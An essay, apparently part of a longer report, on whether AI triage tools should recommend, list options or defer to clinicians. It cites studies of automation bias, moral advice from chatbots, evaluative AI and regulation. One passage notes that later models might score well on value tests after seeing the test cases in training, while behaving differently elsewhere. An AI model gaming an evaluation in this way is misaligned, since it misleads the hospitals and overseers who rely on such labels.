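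A system that presents options without choosing still needs a default for when the medic doesn't answer, since both casualties may get worse during the wait. The screen can start with nothing selected, but the hospital needs a rule for what happens after, say, 20 seconds without a reply. The rule could be to send the team to casualty A, send it to casualty B or draw lots, and none of these is neutral. The best the hospital can do is adopt the rule openly and record when it was used in place of the medic's choice.

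The estimates are the hardest part to make neutral, because the medic can't see how they were made. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use it in decisions such as who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new formula that left out race, to balance accuracy against fairness.

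Triage estimates involve similar choices. "Survival" might mean reaching hospital alive or being alive a month later, and it usually doesn't account for disability. A screen can show which outcome it uses, and outsiders can test whether irrelevant details change the figures. But such tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for, and the medic has no time to repeat them at the scene.

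### Adapting to people's values, or disclosing the system's

Some researchers would rather adapt a system to its users' values than try to keep values out. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. If such a system's value judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine could move back towards doctors deciding what is good for their patients. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's values and goals. Such a system might rank treatments differently for a patient who wants to spend more time at home than for one who wants to live as long as possible.

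Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, see this flexibility as a way around some disagreements. A navigation aid for people with dementia could have one setting for those who put safety first and another for those who put independence first, so nobody would have to decide which value matters more for everyone. This works because each person can have their own setting, but A and B need the same team at the same time. If both say they want the best possible chance of survival, their answers give the system no basis for choosing between them.

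A label could at least show hospitals whose judgments a system they are buying tends to match. Under a proposal called Values In the Model, testers would run each system on a library of cases in which values conflict, then compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. The label might show that a system usually agrees with most insurers and often disagrees with most patients. If a hospital that charges for scans tuned one system and an insurer tuned another, this could explain why the first recommends a scan for a man with back pain and the second recommends physiotherapy and waiting. If a system lists options, its label could also show which kinds the system tends to leave out.

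A label describes a tendency across many cases, so a medic can learn little from it about the one in front of her. The test cases may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test without behaving the same way elsewhere. A short instruction can also change a system's priorities, so a label would have to cover the instructions as well as the model. For example, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 consider growth hormone for a short 14-year-old boy from the viewpoint of his doctor, an insurance company and his parents.

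Researchers who work on aligning language models with human values distinguish three forms of pluralism:

| Form | What the system does | What it would do for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Shows the range of reasonable views | Present both orders and the case for each |
| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a view that someone specifies | Put B first if the hospital wants the most survivors |
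| Distributional pluralism | Matches the spread of views in a population | Put B first 60% of the time if 60% of people would |

Overton pluralism comes closest to presenting options without choosing, although someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. For example, a system that accepted "she is from my unit" as a reasonable ground for treating someone first would offer medics a reason that the First Geneva Convention rules out. Steerable pluralism suits a hospital that has adopted a rule and wants the software to follow it.

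Distributional pluralism makes sense for predicting how people will answer a survey. In triage it would amount to a lottery in which A gets a 40% chance of going first because 40% of people agreed with that order. The system could instead show the medic the percentages and leave the choice to her, but that might push her towards the majority's choice.

### Evaluative AI and how it has done in tests

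Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a different way to leave people in control, which he calls "evaluative AI". It can narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but the user decides which to explore. Miller illustrates the idea with two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence, like evaluative AI, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

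One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how strongly each observation supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose a fast pulse occurs in 80% of casualties who are bleeding internally and 20% of those who are not. The ratio is 4, so the weight is positive and a fast pulse counts as evidence of internal bleeding. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts as evidence against internal bleeding. If the observations are independent, the program can add their weights.

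Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this by asking 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. A model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. People who saw the prediction and the evidence supporting it agreed with it in 74% of the cases where it was wrong. People who saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction, chose the same wrong price in 53% of those cases. They also gave more accurate probabilities and took no longer.

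But they also disagreed with the model more often when it was right, in 24% of those cases compared with 18%. That trade-off is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a better model, the benefit would disappear at about 76% accuracy, or at a lower accuracy if some people who avoided the model's wrong answer chose another wrong one. The evidence could also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, it strongly favored the wrong price for one house, and every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

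Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got less encouraging results. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against this. Their average error score was 0.230, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate. These differences could be due to chance, but the evidence group took significantly longer than people with no help, at 52 seconds per estimate instead of 41. Only 57 of its 91 members looked at the evidence in every round.

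Both studies tested untrained people who were not making medical decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to triage. In it, 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with a running summary of the child's condition, some with the summary followed by a recommendation, and some with no help. The summary listed findings without arguing for or against a treatment, so this wasn't a full test of evaluative AI.

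With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no help, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference compared with no help. But the two displays didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that the recommendation helped. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due to appear, the clinicians moved on before it did.

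All three studies used questions with correct answers. Whether A is bleeding internally also has a correct answer, and evidence for and against could help a medic find it. But a pulse reading isn't evidence about whether saving more people matters more than helping the person who is worst off. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help to determine how much stakeholders value an outcome. He also suggests that designers might hide probabilities so that users don't fix on the most likely option. That may be sensible for a diagnosis, but without the survival chances, a medic can't see how much choosing A would reduce B's chance of survival. One surgeon in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues ignored the recommendations partly because "many of these decisions are based on values and not data."

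### A medic under fire and a committee with a graph

A battlefield may be the hardest place to leave the choice with a person. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes ATRACT, a drone that several British universities are developing for military medics. Its thermal and ordinary cameras are meant to find wounded soldiers. The system would then send their locations and vital signs to the medic and a command post, and the medic would decide whom to treat first. The team had not begun testing it when the article appeared in February.

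The drone may do more than report, since the project's ethics checklist refers to "medical triage recommendations". Lee and colleagues also worry that an enemy could fake a commander's voice and send the drone past badly injured people. As one defence, they propose "non-overridable casualty priority rules". This would make sense if the rules governed only where the drone flies. If they also governed how it ranks casualties, the medic could ignore the ranking but not correct it. The team wants the screen to show as much information as possible about casualties, danger, treatment and evacuation, which may be more than someone under fire can read.

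Officials deciding how to share donated livers have more time. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, based their simulations of US liver policies on patients and organs from 2010 and 2011, and plotted the results for policymakers. One family of policies ranks most patients with this formula:

priority = urgency score − λ × distance from the donor hospital

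Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 500 miles away, and another has a score of 31 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, their priorities are 30 and 30.5, so the nearer patient gets the liver. If λ is 0.005, the priorities are 32.5 and 30.75, and the sicker patient gets it.

Wang calls the choice between such policies a second-order question, while the first-order question is who gets a particular liver. A Pareto front suits the second-order question because officials can study hundreds of policies, ask for others and consult patients before choosing. The front can still mislead them if it leaves out an outcome that patients care about.

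Triage planners could use a front in the same way when they write a rule for cases like A and B.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, but exempts systems used only for military purposes. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act doesn't require a list of options, so a single recommendation that a nurse can overrule could comply. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for triage systems until December 2027 at the latest. A hospital installing one should check which date applies.

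In the United States, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance allowed lists of options to qualify for this exemption, but generally not a single specific recommendation. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software for time-critical decisions remains a problem because the clinician may not have time to review its reasoning. So the display for A and B would probably count as a medical device, even though it recommends nothing.

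In its 2019 statement on AI, revised in October 2025, the World Medical Association says AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. None of these rules requires a system to name the value that each option favours, so a hospital that wants this would have to ask for it when buying the software.

### When a system should recommend or act

If one option dominates all the others even after allowing for errors, there is nothing left to weigh, and the system should recommend that option and explain why instead of just listing them all. It should also make a recommendation when an adopted rule settles the case. If the hospital has decided to save as many people as possible, the screen should put B first and name the rule, so that the medic knows whose judgment she is following. She should still be able to depart from the recommendation if she sees something the system has missed.

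Delay can justify having the system do more than present options. If each casualty's chance of survival falls by one percentage point for every minute the medic takes to decide, a delay of two and a half minutes reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.05, which is as much as treating B first would have gained over treating A first. A medic who takes longer than that would have saved more people, on average, by picking either order at once. When no one can answer in time, or the radio link has failed, the system should follow the default the hospital has adopted.

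A system can also act without asking when the action keeps both options open. It could send a drone to measure A's pulse again, call a second team or direct the first team along a road that leads to both casualties. But even these steps use equipment that someone else may need, so the triage plan should list the ones the system may take without asking.

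## What happens when the choice is left to people

A screen that shows two possible orders of treatment without recommending either helps only if the medic makes her own choice, does so in time, and chooses at least as well as the system would have. The most relevant evidence comes from moral dilemmas, rescue games, emergency departments and the pandemic, and most of it concerns systems that make recommendations rather than list options.

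### How far machine advice moves people

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. The researchers then showed each participant one of the answers before asking about a runaway trolley. In one version, the participant could switch the trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a large stranger off a bridge.

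The advice shifted people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still varied with the advice they had happened to read, so many of them were probably wrong.

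The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember advice may be the ones it influences most. The trolley problems were also hypothetical, and a medic whose mistake could harm someone might think harder.

It is less clear whether a machine has to give reasons to influence people's choices. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found an effect either way. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 dilemmas, found that recommendations with reasons moved people about as much as social pressure from other humans, while bare recommendations had less influence. If that is right, a well-written argument beside one option could still sway a medic even if the triage screen didn't label that option "recommended".

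Trained people also change their minds. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the rest. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, choosing from five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million).

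After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 people changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. The robot and the human adviser had nearly the same influence.

Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since each recommendation drew attention to something that matters. The researchers also gave everyone the advice in the same order and had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Tossell and colleagues conclude that systems should show competing values together. That seems sensible, but they did not test it, because the cadets saw one recommendation at a time.

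### Thirty seconds to choose

In *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues had 428 members of the public make timed decisions as drone operators in an online simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest people. Each player made eight decisions, with three options and 30 seconds for each. Some players received advice from an expert, while others could only accept or veto the expert's decision. The expert was a human character in the game for four decisions and an AI for the other four.

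Players accepted the AI's advice and decisions more often than the human expert's, although the researchers had expected them to rely less on the AI. Players considered humans more morally trustworthy but thought the AI was more capable, and capability seems to have mattered more. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to players' trust.

Accepting the advice could be reasonable, because the researchers never let either expert give clearly bad advice. In half of the decisions the expert favoured the option most likely to succeed, and in the other half the one with the best expected result. In one example, players chose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. The first is more likely to succeed, but the second saves about 44 people on average instead of 28. A player who followed the expert each time would have switched between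 two attitudes to risk, perhaps without noticing.

The researchers excluded another 47 people, about one in ten of those who had passed the comprehension test, because they failed to make a decision on time. They were untrained, and a medic who practises should be quicker, but she would also have to deal with noise, injured people and possibly gunfire.

A veto is of little use if people don't want to correct the machine. *Algorithms as partners in crime*, by the same researchers as the trolley study, found that people given the chance to correct a machine's unethical decisions took advantage of them instead. A medic has less to gain from a bad decision than the participants did, but she might be slow to correct a faulty ranking that put her friends first. The paper suggests reversing the roles, so that a person decides and the machine checks. In triage, the medic could choose between A and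 B before seeing any advice, with the software warning her only if her choice broke an adopted rule.

### Different answers to the same case

People can also change their answers without any advice. Psychologists study this by giving people several dilemmas with the same possible outcomes, such as one death or five, and varying which comes first. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* defines an order effect as people judging the same dilemma differently depending on its place in the sequence. Krügel and colleagues cite research showing that morally irrelevant differences in how a dilemma is described can also lead people to contradict themselves. A medic might therefore choose A after seeing one casualty and B after seeing another, even with the same figures on the screen.

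People also do this with allocation cases, including two of the kidney comparisons that Keswani and colleagues used in their interviews. Some interviewees distrusted their own judgment and hoped an AI would be more impartial. They suspected, for instance, that being parents made them favour patients with children.

A good decision-maker changes her mind when she hears a better argument. A change that comes only from the order of the cases is harder to defend, because two patients with equal claims then get different treatment for no reason that anyone could give them. A fixed rule avoids this, though it can repeat the same mistake every time, as the British liver score did. Someone who believes in hard choices will be less troubled by inconsistent choices, since a person who finds neither option better may reasonably choose patient A on one day and patient B on another, though a relative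 of the patient who wasn't chosen might not accept that explanation.

### What nurses did with a triage tool

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, a study by Taylor and colleagues that Xi summarised in September 2026, offers some evidence about it from real patients. The study followed nurses at three US emergency departments who used an AI tool to assign priorities on the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

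Levin and colleagues, whose co-authors include Taylor, describe how the tool works:

1. It takes facts that nurses already record on arrival, including age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint.
2. It estimates the risk of three outcomes: critical care (meaning intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission.
3. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines which of levels 3 to 5 it recommends.
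4. It shows the nurse the level with a short explanation, and the nurse assigns whatever level she thinks is right.

The researchers compared about 175,000 visits in the six months before and after each department adopted the tool:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent (levels 1 and 2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (level 3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Less urgent (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
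| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Nurses became better at identifying patients who needed critical care, even though they put fewer patients in the top two levels. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, the most urgent patients also moved to critical care more than two hours sooner. But the researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so nobody knows whether more of them survived.

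Nurses also recorded in the tool whether they agreed with its recommendations. Those who often agreed generally did better than the AI would have done alone, while those who rarely agreed did worse. Accepting every recommendation would only have matched the AI, so the nurses who often agreed must have correctly overruled it in some cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that a nurse would improve by agreeing more often. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the nurses who often agreed may have been better nurses who knew when to trust the tool.

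The study also had no group that used the old method at the same time, so other changes in the departments could explain part of the improvement. The results support giving nurses advice they can reject. But because the tool recommended a single triage level, the study provides no evidence about giving nurses a list of options without advice.

Other studies leave the size of automation bias in triage uncertain. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI recommendations agreed with expert nurses' assessments 76% to 92% of the time. This suggests the AI is fairly accurate but doesn't measure how often nurses catch its mistakes. The review also describes nurses at a Jordanian hospital who worried about automation bias. In China, triage nurses have three to five minutes to assess each patient, and those interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes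 of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when AI helps with triage. Nurses who don't know whether they will be held responsible for a recommendation have less reason to check it.

### When a person improves on the system

Adding a person's judgment to a model's doesn't always improve the results. Epocrates reports that in the Mount Sinai test of a model that predicts admissions, combining the nurses' predictions with the model's gave no better results than using the model alone. Whether nurses or a model agree more often with physicians can also depend on the model. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave 53.1% of children the same urgency level as physicians did, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3.

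Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, used an economic model to work out when an organisation benefits from leaving a decision to a person. The person has information that the algorithm lacks, but may want something different from the organisation. Xu proved that leaving the decision to the person helps only if their information could change the decision and the organisation would make the same choice if it had that information.

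Suppose the software puts a casualty's chance of internal bleeding at 25%. The hospital wants anyone above 20% tagged red, but the medic uses red only above 40% because she worries about filling the operating theatres with false alarms. If examining the casualty would change the estimate to either 60% or 10%, she and the hospital would agree in both cases, so the hospital should leave the tag to her. If the examination would change it only to 30% or 10%, she would never use red, even though the hospital would want a red tag at 30%. The hospital would then do better to tag the casualty red without asking her.

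This is a good reason not to require a person's approval for every decision. But the comparison needs a standard, which here is the hospital's 20% threshold. When nobody with authority has decided how to weigh A's claim against B's, there is no such standard for judging the medic's choice to be worse, though she can still be slow, inconsistent or wrong about the facts.

A medic who disagrees with a system can defer to it, overrule it or ask a colleague. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that none of these is always right. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather wait and monitor the patient. The system has compared the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor has heard the patient's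 fears about bleeding. Each recommendation may reflect something the other leaves out, so it helps to find out why they differ before choosing between them. That advice suits a stable patient in hospital better than A and B, who get worse while the medic investigates.

### Triage teams in the pandemic

When US hospitals prepared for ventilator shortages in 2020, many planned to take the choice away from the treating doctors. Under Institute of Medicine guidance, a separate triage team would ration care once a hospital declared a crisis. *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 61 clinicians in April and May 2020 about how this worked in practice.

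One hospital group chose a team for each site, made up of senior critical care nurses and doctors, administrators and an ethicist, and planned to give it only the facts needed for a decision. One clinician liked this approach because knowing more about patients could bias the team. A critical care doctor thought it impractical because it is hard to tell how sick people are without seeing them.

The teams had time to disagree because no patient was waiting for an answer. One member said the chair responded to disagreement by asking everyone to go away and think, and added, "I probably have a different opinion than I did last time we talked." Some hospitals kept their plans from their own staff. One doctor asked the administrators for the triage plan and was told that it existed but that the doctor couldn't see it. The doctor then wrote a separate protocol, which got no real response.

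Some of those interviewed found even preparing for the choice distressing. A clinician who had adapted a ventilator plan said that it "weighs a lot on you" to think of the patients it might exclude and their families. Another found it rewarding to contribute. Most of the interviewees worked at large teaching hospitals, so staff at smaller ones may have had a different experience.

The larger problem was that planners had prepared for the wrong shortages. Hospitals mostly had enough ventilators, so the teams had nothing to decide. But some hospitals ran short of dialysis machines, supplies and nurses without declaring a crisis. Kidney doctors then rationed treatment themselves by starting dialysis later and cutting sessions to two hours. "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care," one of them said. The plans were meant to spare bedside doctors from rationing, yet these doctors had to do it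 without a rule or a committee. A triage system that hands difficult choices to people could fail in the same way if its designers define a difficult choice too narrowly.

### What a minute of thought costs

Even good deliberation takes time, which lowers A's and B's chances of survival. If each casualty's chance falls by 0.02 a minute, twice the rate assumed earlier, the expected number of survivors falls by 0.04 a minute. The delay then cancels out the 0.05 advantage of the better order after 0.05 ÷ 0.04 = 1.25 minutes, or 75 seconds. If ten casualties are all waiting for her and getting worse at the same rate, this happens after 15 seconds.

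These limits assume that only the number of survivors matters. Someone who also cares about the worst-placed person can use the earlier score, which adds a weight times the lowest individual chance:

| Weight on the lowest chance | Better order | Difference in score | When delay costs more than the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B first | 0.05 | After 75 seconds |
| 0.1 | B first | 0.02 | After 29 seconds |
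| One sixth | Neither | 0 | At once |
| 0.3 | A first | 0.04 | After 52 seconds |
| 1 | A first | 0.25 | After 4 minutes 10 seconds |

The closer two options are in score, the less time the choice between them deserves. At a weight of one sixth, the two orders score the same, so any time the medic spends choosing between them is lost. This weakens the argument that systems should hand over close calls, because a careful choice improves the score least in those cases. Only the value of the medic's own commitment, which the score doesn't measure, could justify the delay.

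Thinking doesn't always take extra time, though. If the team needs two minutes to drive to a junction from which it can reach either casualty, the medic can spend those two minutes deciding who to help first.

### Ways to make deferral work

**Settling the values beforehand** would leave the medic less to decide. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, with 21 people who had no medical background. The participants played doctors in a pandemic, with 16 patients in each round, three intensive care beds and six ordinary hospital beds. They worked alone at first, and in later rounds they got advice from an AI, split the patients with it, or gave it instructions and let it sort everyone.

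When the AI sorted everyone under instructions, participants reported less moral strain. But they had less control, and the decisions followed the ethical guidelines less closely than when they took its advice or divided the work with it. The instructions were crude, stating only whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count, and in which direction. They left out most of what a triage plan would cover. With so few participants, this is a weak test of advance decisions in general, but it suggests that a few questions about someone's values are a poor substitute for a plan. Even a detailed plan can cover the wrong resource, as the dialysis shortages showed.

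A time limit with a published default would cap the harm from delay. With a 20-second limit, waiting for the medic would reduce the expected number of survivors by at most about 0.013. The closest test is the game in which players had 30 seconds to veto an expert's decision, but it provides no evidence about how well a default works because the researchers excluded anyone who missed a deadline. A default could also discourage people from choosing, since a tired medic can let the time run out and let the default decide. The hospital could check for this in its record of when the default was used.

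Training with the display should make medics faster, but familiarity alone may not make them more independent. After three months with an adviser, half the cadets still changed their answer when it gave them advice. Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately planted the wrong recommendations in their trauma study and told clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. A hospital could run similar drills and tell staff afterwards which errors they had missed. It should also count the good advice they rejected, since Lee and colleagues worry that medics may rely on their battlefield drone too little as well as too much. None of these studies tested whether such drills help.

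**Deferring only when the options are close** would reduce interruptions, but it also seems to be untested, and much depends on what "close" means. If it means physicians disagree, the system could still interrupt often, because physicians were so divided in the audit of 50 dilemmas. If it means the scores are nearly equal under an adopted weight, little is at stake and the system could use the default. If it means reasonable weights favor different options, a great deal may be at stake, but a medic with 75 seconds has no better way to choose a weight than a public body with a year. She is more likely to improve the decision when she can see something the system can't detect, such as blood spreading under B's coat.
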